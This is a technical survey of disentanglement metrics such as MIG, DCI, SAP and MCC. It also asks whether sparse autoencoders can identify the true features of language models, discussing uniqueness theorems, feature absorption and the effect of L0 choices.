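MIG and DCI disentanglement each summarise a table relating codes to factors. Two such metrics can disagree because their formulas measure different properties or because their tables differ. Locatello and colleagues separated these causes by applying every formula to every kind of table. They filled the tables with mutual information, with importances from gradient boosted trees (a model that sums the predictions of many small decision trees), or with the accuracy of a linear classifier given one code at a time.

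With the original metrics, MIG agreed better with DCI disentanglement than with SAP, even though MIG and SAP both measure whether each factor has a single code. When the formulas used the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness always correlated strongly with one another, and MIG and SAP correlated less with DCI disentanglement. So MIG and SAP had agreed weakly because they used different tables, and some of the agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement had hidden a difference in what they measure.

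Conversely, changing the table while keeping the formula generally changed how the models ranked, and the size of the change depended on the data set. The formulas of MIG and SAP were less sensitive to the table than those of DCI disentanglement and Modularity. Modularity's correlation with the other formulas varied greatly across tables, which may be why it was the exception among the original metrics.

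The tables differ in their details as well as their totals. Locatello and colleagues deleted entries below a threshold and checked which factors still shared a code. In one of the best Shapes3D models, object colour and size shared a code in the table of tree importances, while viewing angle and wall colour shared one in the mutual information table. The classifier table used by SAP has many small nonzero entries, which Locatello and colleagues attribute to chance correlations and difficulty fitting a separate classifier to every code.

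The differences in the table are clearest for an angle stored as a sine and a cosine. MIG gives this pair 0 because the two codes have equal mutual information with the angle, but Carbonneau and colleagues obtained a SAP of 0.6. For angles spread evenly from 0 to 360 degrees, a linear regression on the sine explains 61% of the variance, while one on the cosine explains none, so SAP scores the pair as if only the sine encoded the angle.

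### The choice of models

How strongly the metrics agree also depends on which models researchers compare. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs on both Cars3D and SmallNORB with 36 combinations of settings, varying β from 0.001 to 100 and the number of codes from 2 to 64. They measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient, the share of model pairs that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The coefficient was often small and sometimes negative, even for metrics designed to measure the same property. Two practitioners who tuned the same model with different metrics would therefore have chosen different settings.

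With only 36 models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings is often 0.1 or 0.2 away from zero, so chance may explain some of the weak and negative values. The strong correlations mostly had the same sign on both data sets. Still, the contrast with the study by Locatello and colleagues makes sense, because they gave every model ten codes. A model with 64 codes has many to spare, and spare codes make it possible to have one property without another.

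*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) found that metrics which agree at around 10 dimensions disagree significantly at around 1,000. The paper examines self-supervised networks that learn to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image, without comparing different images. These networks usually need around 1,000 dimensions.

A network with 1,000 codes and random weights gets a FactorVAE score of 61.4% on dSprites, close to the scores of many trained VAEs with ten codes. Guessing among the five factors would give 20%. Among 1,000 random functions of an image, some are likely to respond more to position than to size by chance, which is enough to raise the score.

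Representation size biases other metrics in different directions. Adding codes lowers MIG and SAP because it is harder for the best code to stand out from the second best. DCI disentanglement favours large representations because its boosted trees tend to use few codes and give the rest almost no importance. The result of comparing a 10-code VAE with a 1,000-code network can therefore depend as much on how the metric handles size as on how the codes are arranged.

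The study proposes a replacement called MED, which fills the table with mutual information, rescales the entries for each factor so they add up to 1, and applies the DCI disentanglement formula. MED is also much faster than DCI with boosted trees, taking less than 20 seconds instead of more than 14 hours for one 1,000-code model on Cars3D.

MED probably has this problem too, since estimates of mutual information from finite data are slightly above zero even for unrelated variables. With 10,000 images and 20 bins for both code and factor, the average error for such variables is about 0.026 bits. If ten codes matched their factors perfectly and 990 contained only noise, the estimates for the noise codes would add up to about 26 bits for each factor, while a factor with 20 equally likely values has only 4.3 bits. The noise would therefore make up most of the table's total and lower the score.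 A variant of MED that scores only the most disentangled codes for each factor avoids much of this, but it measures only whether a good subset of codes exists.

### Codes built to expose the metrics

When two metrics disagree about a trained model, we can't tell which is right, because nobody knows exactly how the model's codes relate to the factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues therefore tested the metrics on constructed examples. They checked whether each metric gives a high score to every representation that has the property it is meant to measure, and a low score to every one that lacks it. BetaVAE, FactorVAE, DCI disentanglement and SAP failed both tests, and MIG passed both.

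MIG still gives the combined code a perfect score, and the argument for MIG assumes that the factors are unrelated. If position and hue are correlated, a code for hue also contains information about position, so the gap between the best and second-best codes for position shrinks even though the codes are perfect. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments with at least five factors, MIG for perfect codes fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99.

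Sepliarskaia and colleagues also built a family of representations on which the metrics give almost any combination of scores. There are two factors with 1 bit of entropy each, and three codes. The first code has ε bits of information about the first factor only, and the third has ε bits about the second factor only. The second code is shared and has ε₁ bits about each. They derive

MIG = |ε − ε₁|

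DCI disentanglement = ε / (ε + ε₁)

and find that the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are perfect whatever the two values are. The table works out four cases.

| Separate codes (ε) | Shared code (ε₁) | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |

When ε is 0.1 and ε₁ is 0.9, a code that mixes the factors holds almost all the information, yet MIG is as high as when the separate codes hold almost all of it. When ε is 0.1 and ε₁ is 0.001, the codes contain little information, but DCI disentanglement is nearly perfect because it depends only on proportions.

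Carbonneau and colleagues changed codes gradually to see whether scores fall along with the property they measure. One experiment starts with exact copies of eight factors and ends with codes that each mix two factors equally, which still get a perfect BetaVAE score. With ideal tables, these final codes score 0.67 on DCI disentanglement and 0.86 on Modularity. Their MIG is 0 because two codes are equally informative about each factor. MIG would also be 0 if every code mixed all eight factors equally, so it can't distinguish mild mixing from complete mixing.

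Another experiment blended perfect codes with random noise. Blending doesn't change the arrangement of the codes, so a metric of arrangement should ideally stay high until only noise is left. Metrics based on mutual information dropped early, because even a little noise moves values into neighbouring bins. DCI was much more robust, since prediction models average noise away. But when the prediction model was a lasso, DCI disentanglement and completeness were still above 0.3 for codes that were pure noise, because the lasso finds a few accidental relationships and the formulas use only their relative sizes.

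These experiments show that a metric can fail, but not how often it fails on learned codes. The failures matter most when researchers compare methods that arrange their codes differently, such as one that tends to leave codes empty and one that fills them all.

### Four properties of a good metric

Joshi and colleagues took the constructed approach further in February 2026, for the metrics that papers on identifiability use most. They drew true factors from a known distribution and computed the codes directly from them, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples. No network was trained, so any wrong score is the metric's fault. They propose that a metric should have four properties:

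1. The score depends on the codes and not on how strongly the factors correlate with one another.
2. The score is perfect if the codes contain every factor that can vary freely, and lower if one of these is missing.
3. Adding codes doesn't change the score if the factors remain equally recoverable.
4. Codes unrelated to the factors score about 0.

None of the metrics they tested has all four.

**Correlated factors.** Suppose position p and hue h have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, and the codes are p + εh and εp + h, with ε between 0 and 1. Both codes mix the factors. Joshi and colleagues show that each code's correlation with its main factor, and hence the MCC in this case, is

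(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.9, the MCC is 0.74 if the factors are uncorrelated and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.9, even though the codes are equally mixed in both cases. Across the experiments, the MCC of mixed codes reached 0.97, which is hardly distinguishable from a perfect score.

One could defend the high MCC here, because a mixture of position and hue predicts position well on data where the two nearly always change together. The score becomes misleading when someone expects the position code to stay constant while only the hue changes, which is usually the reason for wanting separate codes.

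DCI disentanglement was close to 0 for these mixtures. Joshi and colleagues call it overly sensitive, but this criticism seems too harsh. They measure entanglement by the condition number of the mixing matrix, which is the ratio of its greatest stretch to its least. A 45-degree rotation has the lowest possible condition number, 1, because it stretches nothing, yet it mixes two factors equally. Their matrices are built from random rotations, so even those with a low condition number usually mix every factor into every code. DCI disentanglement measures whether each code captures only one factor, so it should be near 0 for such mixtures.

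**Missing factors.** When Joshi and colleagues kept one of ten independent factors and dropped the rest, the MCC was still 1, because their version averages only over matched pairs and so leaves out factors without a code. Dividing by the number of factors instead would give 0.1. R² was roughly equal to the share of factors kept, as one would hope.

Their results for DCI disentanglement are inconsistent. In their overview, they report a perfect score with nine of ten factors lost, which matches their proof, but in describing the experiment they say the score declines steadily as factors are dropped. The proof assumes that a missing factor adds nothing to the table of importances. Some software for tree-based models rescales the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even when the codes can't predict the factor. A missing factor then counts as much as any other, with its importance scattered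 over the codes by chance. With this rescaling, DCI disentanglement is 0.35 if five of ten factors are missing and their importance is spread evenly, and 0 if only one code is left. The rescaling may explain the discrepancy, and it means that two implementations of the metric could give 1 and 0 for the same code.

Codes can omit a factor without losing information if the factors they do encode determine it. When the omitted factor was the cube of another, both R² and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. They fell when it depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current metric detects such a dependence. For R² and DCI, however, the limit may lie in the model used to predict factors from codes, since a model that could learn to multiply two codes would recover the voltage.

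Joshi and colleagues then increased the number of codes per factor while keeping every code a linear mix of several factors. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten. They don't explain the rise, but a likely cause is that a few of the 50 random mixtures of five factors come close to single factors by chance, and the prediction model relies on those few, so they dominate the score. With 20 factors and 40 codes, mixed codes still scored clearly below unmixed ones on both DCI disentanglement and the MCC, so the problem arises mainly when there are many codes per factor.

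The MCC has the opposite problem when several codes together represent one factor, and its score is too low. It was about 0.85 when each factor was represented by a sine and a cosine, and about 0.65 when each had ten codes, each active for a different range of values. The factors are fully recoverable in both cases, but the MCC matches each factor with only one code. R² fell sharply when the extra codes were nonlinear mixtures. All three metrics stayed the same only when the extra codes were rescaled copies of the factors.

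These results are relevant to sparse autoencoders, which, as Joshi and colleagues note, have many more codes than there are known factors.

### Noise and small samples

For the fourth property, Joshi and colleagues replaced the codes with random numbers. R² stayed near 0, but the MCC reached 0.83 when the numbers of codes and factors were each half the number of samples. They conclude that the ratio of codes to samples, m/n, determines this inflation, and that the MCC is unreliable when the ratio is above about 0.1.

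Their own derivation doesn't support this rule. Over n samples, the correlation between a factor and an unrelated code is rarely exactly zero. It varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The MCC looks for the best match among m codes, and the largest of m such correlations is roughly

√(2 log m / n)

with the natural logarithm. The number of codes enters only through its logarithm, so it matters much less than the number of samples.

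| Codes (m) | Samples (n) | Ratio m/n | √(2 log m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 8.2 | 0.18 |

Ten codes with 20 samples and 4,096 codes with 8,192 samples have the same ratio of codes to samples, but the formula gives 0.48 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Similarly, 4,096 codes with 500 samples should produce slightly less inflation than ten codes with 100 samples, although the ratio is about 80 times higher.

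The experiments could still have suggested the rule. Joshi and colleagues list formula values of 0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68 for ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. These match the formula's results for ten codes with 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples. If they did keep ten codes throughout, the ratio rose only because the number of samples fell, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the sample size.

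The score of 0.83 is still puzzling. Joshi and colleagues say it exceeds the formula's 0.48 because the formula is loose when there are few codes and because extreme correlations are more common in small samples. But with 20 samples, correlations between unrelated variables have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the largest of ten averages only about 0.43. Chance would produce a score near 0.83 only with a handful of samples. The score is therefore a poor guide to what happens with hundreds of samples.

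Joshi and colleagues apply their rule to a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations and a few hundred samples. The formula gives an MCC of about 0.2 for noise in this setting. That is high enough to distort a comparison between low scores, but too low to make noise look like successful recovery.

The DCI disentanglement score for noise also seems to depend on the implementation. Joshi and colleagues found that it was close to 0 with many samples, but Carbonneau and colleagues got more than 0.3 with only eight codes for 20,000 samples.

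### What to report

All these papers recommend that researchers state which property they are measuring, but their other recommendations differ. Locatello and colleagues recommend applying the DCI formulas to a table of tree importances or of mutual information, and ideally to both. They also ask anyone proposing a new metric to specify how the table is estimated, how many examples this takes and what biases the estimate has. Reporting results for both tables is useful because a ranking that changes with the table can't be attributed to the models alone.

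Carbonneau and colleagues prefer separate scores for separate properties. Sepliarskaia and colleagues advise choosing a metric to suit the property a method was designed for, but also propose a single score, 3CharM. It finds the code that best isolates each factor, subtracts that code's information about its second-strongest factor from its information about the main one, and adds up the results. Unlike MIG, 3CharM gives the combined code 0 and the copies 1. It also gives 1 to the codes (p, h, p + h), because the mixed code doesn't affect the score once better ones exist. 3CharM therefore suits someone who can pick out the good codes afterwards, which normally requires labels.

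Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many codes as factors. For correlated factors they prefer R², which is good for checking whether the factors are linearly recoverable but not for testing disentanglement. When there are more codes than factors, they recommend using several metrics and comparing the results with those for representations that have one code per factor.

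They also recommend scoring random codes with the same numbers of codes, samples and factors, and reporting that score next to the real one. This takes little compute and is more informative than any rule about ratios. It would have revealed that the lasso gives noise a score of 0.3, but not that the FactorVAE score of 61.4% was inflated, because codes unrelated to the images would score only about 20% on dSprites. Detecting that inflation requires a second baseline, an untrained network of the same size that receives the same images.

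## Does the theorem apply to sparse dictionaries?

The 2019 theorem does not apply directly to sparse autoencoders. Its proof constructs an entangled model that fits the data as well as the true one, but that model usually needs a nonlinear decoder, and an SAE's decoder is linear. SAEs also favour sparse solutions, and this preference can distinguish the true features from a rotated version of them. But it is still an inductive bias, and it favours the wrong features for some patterns common in language.

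### Comparing the premises

| | Theorem 1 | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Map from hidden quantities to data | Unrestricted | Linear |
| Each hidden quantity | Has a density | Is exactly zero on most inputs |
| Relations between them | Independent, though the argument extends to dependent factors | Often dependent |
| Their number | At least two, and usually far fewer than the dimensions of the data | Usually more than the dimensions of the data |
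| Observations | Separate draws without labels | The same |

The biggest difference between the theorem's setting and a sparse autoencoder is that the SAE's decoder is linear. Suppose the activations are x = a₁g₁ + … + aₙgₙ. The proof would replace the coefficients a with mixed coefficients â = f(a), and the decoder would have to compute f⁻¹(â) before adding up the directions. Since f transforms each coefficient to be normally distributed, rotates the results and then reverses the transformation, f⁻¹ is generally nonlinear, and an SAE's decoder can't compute it. f⁻¹ is linear if the coefficients are already normally distributed, which is also the case in which linear ICA fails, but coefficients that are zero on most inputs are far from normal.

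Exact zeros also break the first step of the proof, which replaces each factor by its percentile. If a feature is absent from 95% of inputs, zero spans the bottom 95% of percentiles rather than having a single one. But zeros alone don't rule out every alternative set of coefficients. Suppose a feature for Korean text and a feature for citations are never active together and have the same distribution of strengths. One new coefficient could record strong activations of the Korean feature and weak activations of the citation feature, and another could record the rest. The new coefficients would have the same joint distribution as the old ones, although each mixes two features. A nonlinear decoder could convert them back to the old ones, but a linear decoder could not, because each coefficient would need two directions.

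The SAE problem is harder in one respect. An activation vector usually has fewer entries than there are features, so even someone who knew every feature's true direction might be unable to tell which features were active.

### How sparsity breaks the tie

Take two perpendicular features, g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), and suppose that exactly one of them is active on each input. The true dictionary has an L0 of 1. Now rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees, to d₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and d₂ = (1, −1)/√2. An activation of 3g₁ becomes 2.12d₁ + 2.12d₂, and an activation of 3g₂ becomes 2.12d₁ − 2.12d₂. The rotated dictionary still rebuilds every input exactly, but its L0 is 2. The sum of the absolute coefficients, which the original SAE design penalises, rises from 3 to 4.24. (ReLU doesn't allow the negative coefficient, so a ReLU SAE would need another latent pointing along −d₂. The L0 would still be 2.)

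The true dictionary's L0 advantage shrinks as features become active more often. If each of the two features is active independently with probability p, and its strength varies, the true dictionary has an average L0 of 2p. Both rotated latents are active whenever either feature is, so their average L0 is 2p(2 − p). At p = 0.05, these values are 0.10 and 0.195. At p = 1, both are 2, so counting active latents no longer distinguishes the true dictionary from the rotated one.

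### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Comparing the true dictionary with one rotation doesn't rule out other dictionaries that are just as sparse. Signal processing researchers studied this question long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Their answer depends on the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others.

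A coefficient vector is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. If two different k-sparse vectors gave the same activation, their difference would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. A spark above 2k rules this out. The five directions of the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy network have a spark of 3, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. The coefficients are therefore guaranteed to be unique only when one feature is active at a time.

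This condition concerns a known dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, showed that it is also enough for an unknown one if the data are varied enough. Let A be a dictionary of m directions, with k < m, and suppose that:

- different k-sparse coefficient vectors always produce different data under A;
- for every possible set of k directions, the data include k + 1 vectors made from that set, with strengths drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

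Then, with probability 1, any dictionary B of m directions that reconstructs all the data exactly from k-sparse coefficients is the same as A up to the order and scale of its directions. The coefficients match in the same way. The theorem does not assume that B satisfies the condition on A.

The proof is short when k = 1, because every data vector is a multiple of one direction in A and of one direction in B. Two directions of A can't share a direction of B, because they would then be parallel and A would have a spark of 2. Each direction of A therefore has its own counterpart in B. When k = 2, the data lie in planes. The plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. The theorem about pairs of images isolates a factor in much the same way, by finding what different shared sets have in common.

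The theorem assumes k + 1 vectors for each combination of k active directions. With 4,096 directions and three active at a time, that is about 46 billion vectors, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a closely related guarantee unsatisfying because it needs so much data. This amount is sufficient but may not be necessary, so an SAE trained on less data might still find the right dictionary.

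Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that the data needn't contain every combination. Roughly, it's enough that each feature is the only one shared by all the combinations that contain it. If 10,000 features are arranged in a square grid, and only a whole row or a whole column can be active at once, then 200 combinations are enough, because a row and a column share exactly one feature. The theorem also allows a little noise and a dictionary that is somewhat too large. In the grid example, a dictionary with 12,000 directions would still have to contain at least 8,000 of the true ones, up to a small error. However, the theorem requires an astronomical number of data vectors from each row and column.

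The spark is also impractical to compute for large dictionaries, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes. The coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two directions, is easier to compute and gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose s directions of length 1, multiplied by nonzero weights, sum to zero. The others must cancel the one with the largest weight, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so s − 1 is at least 1/μ and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. A coherence of 0.1 therefore gives a spark of at least 11, which guarantees unique coefficients for up to five active features.

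This guarantee is too weak for SAEs of realistic size. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses 4,096 latents for 768-dimensional activations in its experiments, with 40 active at a time. Coherence guarantees unique coefficients here only if every two dictionary directions have an absolute cosine below 0.013, but any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.0325. The coefficients may still be unique, because the coherence condition is stricter than necessary. Almost every dictionary of this size has a spark of 769, which guarantees uniqueness for up to 384 active latents. Even then, a small reconstruction error can change the coefficients a lot.

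### The sparsest dictionary can be wrong

The uniqueness theorems require features to occur in varied combinations, but some features never do. Suppose feature A is active on 30% of inputs and feature B on 10%, and B never occurs without A. Let the features be perpendicular and always have strength 1 when active. A dictionary with the two true directions has an L0 of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

An alternative dictionary replaces these latents with one for "A alone", with direction g_A, and one for "A with B", with direction (g_A + g_B)/√2. The first fires on 20% of inputs and the second on 10%, so the L0 is 0.3.

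| Input | Share of inputs | True latents active | Alternative latents active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| A with B | 10% | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the data perfectly. The average sum of coefficients falls from 0.4 to 0.34, so the usual penalty is also lower for the alternative. An SAE's encoder can easily compute the new activations, which are ReLU(a − b) and √2·b, where a and b are the strengths of the two features.

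Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption. The latent for A appears to detect A but doesn't fire when B is present, because the latent for B then represents A as well. They trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features with fixed strengths. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed pair in place of those two features but still recovered the other two. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

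The same thing happens in language models. Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and found a latent that fires on words beginning with S, but not on "short". Another latent fires on "short", and its direction includes a component of the "starts with S" direction, which the researchers had found separately by training a classifier on labelled words. Switching off this second latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but it didn't have this effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. The component was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the first latent would otherwise have supplied.

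Absorption is consistent with the uniqueness theorems. In the example, the data contain A alone and A with B, but never B alone, so every combination that contains B also contains A, which violates the condition in Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem. If we allow only one active latent per input, the proof for k = 1 shows that "A alone" and "A with B" are the only pair that works. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* cites a proof that an SAE limited to its K largest activations has unique features if it reaches exact sparsity and zero error. The absorbed dictionary meets both requirements with K = 1, so its features are unique even though they are wrong.

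Absorption lowers L0 only if the strengths of A and B stay in a fixed ratio. If they vary independently, one latent can't rebuild both features exactly. But the penalty on the sum of coefficients can still be lower with absorption. For example, when A has strength 2 and B has strength 1, the coefficients of the true latents add up to 3. The absorbed dictionary uses "A alone" at 1 and "A with B" at 1.41, which add up to 2.41.

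Spare latents can make the problem worse because they allow merging even when neither feature depends on the other. Suppose features A and B are independent and each is active on 10% of inputs. With a third latent, an SAE can use one latent for only A, one for only B and one for both together, which reduces L0 from 0.20 to 0.19. This reduction is small, and the third latent might be more useful elsewhere, but an SAE with many more latents than features could make many such reductions.

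### Guarantees that depend on the data

The uniqueness theorems describe dictionaries that fit the data exactly, but they don't establish that training will find one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee that covers training. In its model, activations are sparse sums of feature directions, and the coefficients can't be negative because the opposite of a feature would often mean something quite different.

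Their algorithm adjusts each latent's bias, the number added before ReLU, during training. Lowering the bias makes a latent fire less often, and raising it can revive a latent that never fires. They proved that under specified conditions this procedure recovers every feature, and they believe it is the first such guarantee for an SAE training method. The guarantee is stronger than a proof that a good solution exists, because it shows that training finds one. But it applies only to data drawn from their statistical model, so a researcher needs some other reason to think that a language model's activations fit that statistical model.

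Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about ordinary SAEs in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They derived a formula for the optimal solution and showed that this solution generally fails to recover the true features in full, with some features shrinking and others vanishing. When the features are extremely sparse, however, the optimum is unique and recovers them all. They also proposed a weighted training loss that shifts the emphasis from reconstructing the activations to reconstructing the features. Their results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues changed the training method and made their own assumptions about the data.

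"Extremely sparse" is a strong condition. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the probability of each feature being inactive approaches 1. Inputs with two or more active features then become negligible, and the loss depends only on how well the SAE reconstructs each feature alone. This approximation also requires the number of features to be small. The paper's synthetic benchmark has 1,000 independent features, each inactive at least 99% of the time. If each is active 1% of the time, an average input has ten active features, and only about one input in 2,300 has exactly one. At that rate, the approximation would ignore nearly all of the benchmark's data.

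### Zero error without the true features

Tang and colleagues also assume independent features whose directions barely overlap. Under these assumptions, an SAE that uses the true directions in both its encoder and its decoder has almost no error. But when there are more latents than features, other solutions can also bring the approximate loss to zero, and some of them recover none of the features. The same analysis covers several related methods, including transcoders, which predict the output of part of a network from that part's input.

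This result is less surprising than it sounds because it concerns reconstruction error, not sparsity penalties. A ReLU autoencoder with 1,024 latents can reconstruct any 512-dimensional activation by giving each neuron one latent for positive values and another for negative values. Its reconstruction error is then zero, but it has no interesting features. A sparsity penalty would normally give this solution a high loss.

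Limiting the number of active latents can also remove the ambiguity. If only one latent may fire, it must point in the direction of a feature to reconstruct that feature when it occurs alone. If two may fire, the SAE can instead reconstruct the feature as the sum of two other directions. Tang and colleagues' result is therefore most worrying for SAEs that allow more active latents than are needed to reconstruct the data.

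Even if the best solution is correct, training may stop at a different one. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. One latent responds to both features and rebuilds each as half of their sum. Adjusting this latent can't reduce the error, because one direction can't rebuild two perpendicular features. The other latent never fires, so it receives no training signal and stays dead. This explains why the common practice of restarting dead latents during training can help.

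The general theorem shows that solutions of this kind exist for every way of grouping features that an encoder can implement. These solutions are partial minima: changing only the decoder can't improve them, and neither can changing only the encoder while the same features activate the same latents. Changing both at once might improve them, so the theorem doesn't prove that training usually gets stuck there.

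Tang and colleagues apply the same idea to absorption. If one latent can represent all breeds of dog, another grouping can give Border Collies their own latent and leave the other breeds together. This shows that absorption is possible, but not that training favors it. The example with A and B gives a reason it would, which is that absorption lowers L0. Tang and colleagues also assume that features are independent, which doesn't fit a hierarchy, since a feature for dogs that is active whenever a breed is active can't be independent of the breeds.

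They propose fixing some latents near directions the researcher already knows, such as the average activation for a labelled class of images. This is supervision, and it removes alternatives much as labels for a few images do for a VAE.

### The wrong number of active latents

Reducing the number of active latents too far creates a different problem, because training will then move an SAE away from the correct features even if it starts from them. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proves that when an SAE's L0 is below the true number of active features, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the squared error.

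An SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by using the latent for one feature to partly reconstruct a correlated feature that has no latent. Suppose an SAE has a latent for feature B but none for feature A. If A is present on 60% of inputs with B and 30% of inputs without it, the best estimate for A is 0.6 when B is active and 0.3 otherwise. The SAE can put 0.3 of A's direction into its fixed offset and another 0.3 into the latent for B. If A is instead present on only 10% of inputs with B, the latent for B gets −0.2 of A's direction. The latent for B contains none of A's direction only if A is equally common with and without B.

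Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern in a toy model with five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time. The fifth feature was correlated with the other four, which were not correlated with each other. At the true L0 of 2, the SAE learned the features correctly. When training started from the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that negative correlations are very common in language, so a latent for French poetry could pick up a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

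In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an average squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Raising the L0 to 11 later in training didn't fully repair the trained SAE's features. SAEs with too high an L0 also mixed features, but they kept many correct latents, and lowering the L0 to 11 during training led to the right solution.

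However, setting the right L0 doesn't prevent absorption. In the earlier example the true L0 is 0.4, and an SAE allowed up to 0.4 latents per input can rebuild the data perfectly with either dictionary, so reconstruction error alone doesn't favor the true one.

### Recovering a direction or a firing pattern

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) shows that the objective itself can cause several of these failures, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In its model, merging and splitting features can be optimal from the start, while absorption arises as earlier latents change what is left for later ones to explain.

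The paper also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering the inputs on which it is active, and shows that neither generally implies the other. In the absorbed dictionary, for example, the latent for "A alone" has exactly the right direction for A but misses a third of the inputs containing A. The latent for "A with B" fires on exactly the inputs that contain B, but half of its squared length lies along A. A researcher would accept the first latent as A if they compared only directions, and the second as B if they compared only activations.

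The SAE's simple encoder is another obstacle. It computes each activation with one linear function followed by ReLU, which may not be able to reproduce a true feature's firing pattern.

### Conditions for two SAEs to agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* studies when two SAEs must find the same features, rather than whether those features are the true ones. It first proves that agreement on the dictionary isn't enough, because for some dictionaries different encoders can achieve the same accuracy while activating different latents. A simple example is a dictionary of three unit vectors in a plane, d₁, d₂ and d₃, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Since d₂ = d₁ + d₃, the vector d₁ + d₂ can also be written as 2d₁ + d₃, and both forms use two latents.

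The main theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionaries and the coefficients of two SAEs nearly agree, up to order and sign:

- Both SAEs reconstruct nearly every activation with at most a small error ε.
- Their directions are nearly perpendicular in the combinations that matter. If z contains coefficients only for latents active on either of two inputs, then ‖Dz‖² must lie between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖² for some small δ.
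- Latents occur in varied combinations. For any latent, two random inputs must have some chance of sharing that latent and no other, and any two latents must sometimes be active separately.
- The strengths in each combination vary freely enough to fill a region, instead of always keeping the same ratio.

The disagreement shrinks to zero as ε does. The perpendicularity condition is weaker than the classical version, which covers every possible combination of k latents, and researchers can estimate the weaker condition on a trained SAE. The paper adds a training penalty to encourage this condition. It also allows negative coefficients, so that a concept and its opposite don't need separate latents. One version replaces the encoder with a more powerful one that works in several steps.

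These conditions apply to what the SAEs learned, not to the true features. If A and B were latents, they would violate the third condition, because any two inputs that share B also share A. The absorbed latents "A alone" and "A with B" can satisfy it because they never occur together. If their strengths vary freely and the SAEs meet the other conditions, the theorem would guarantee that the SAEs agree on the absorbed features. This agreement is statistical identifiability, and the paper does not claim that the features agreed on are the true ones.

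### What is known about language models

Nobody has shown that any language model satisfies all the conditions of even one of these recovery theorems. Some conditions are false for familiar features of language, and others concern quantities that researchers can't observe.

| Assumption | Status in language models |
|---|---|
| Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions | A plausible hypothesis that fits many observations, but unproven |
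| Features are independent | False for many features |
| Every pair of features sometimes occurs separately | False when one feature implies another |
| Directions are nearly perpendicular | Unknown for the true features and doubtful in general |
| Very few features are active at once | Unknown, because the true L0 is unknown |
| Reconstruction is exact | False for trained SAEs |

Independence is the easiest assumption to reject. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of the word "Canada", which might activate features for countries, North America, nouns and words starting with C. If the model also has a feature for Canada itself, that feature is active only when all the others are. Such hierarchies also violate the requirement for varied combinations, and they allow a sparse autoencoder to lower its training loss through absorption.

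The doubts about perpendicular directions come partly from superposition, which forces directions to overlap. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) think high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models, because the models are complicated and their features are correlated. They describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE and forces the SAE's directions to be perpendicular. This can make the decomposition unique, but it changes the model, so it can't establish which features the original model used.

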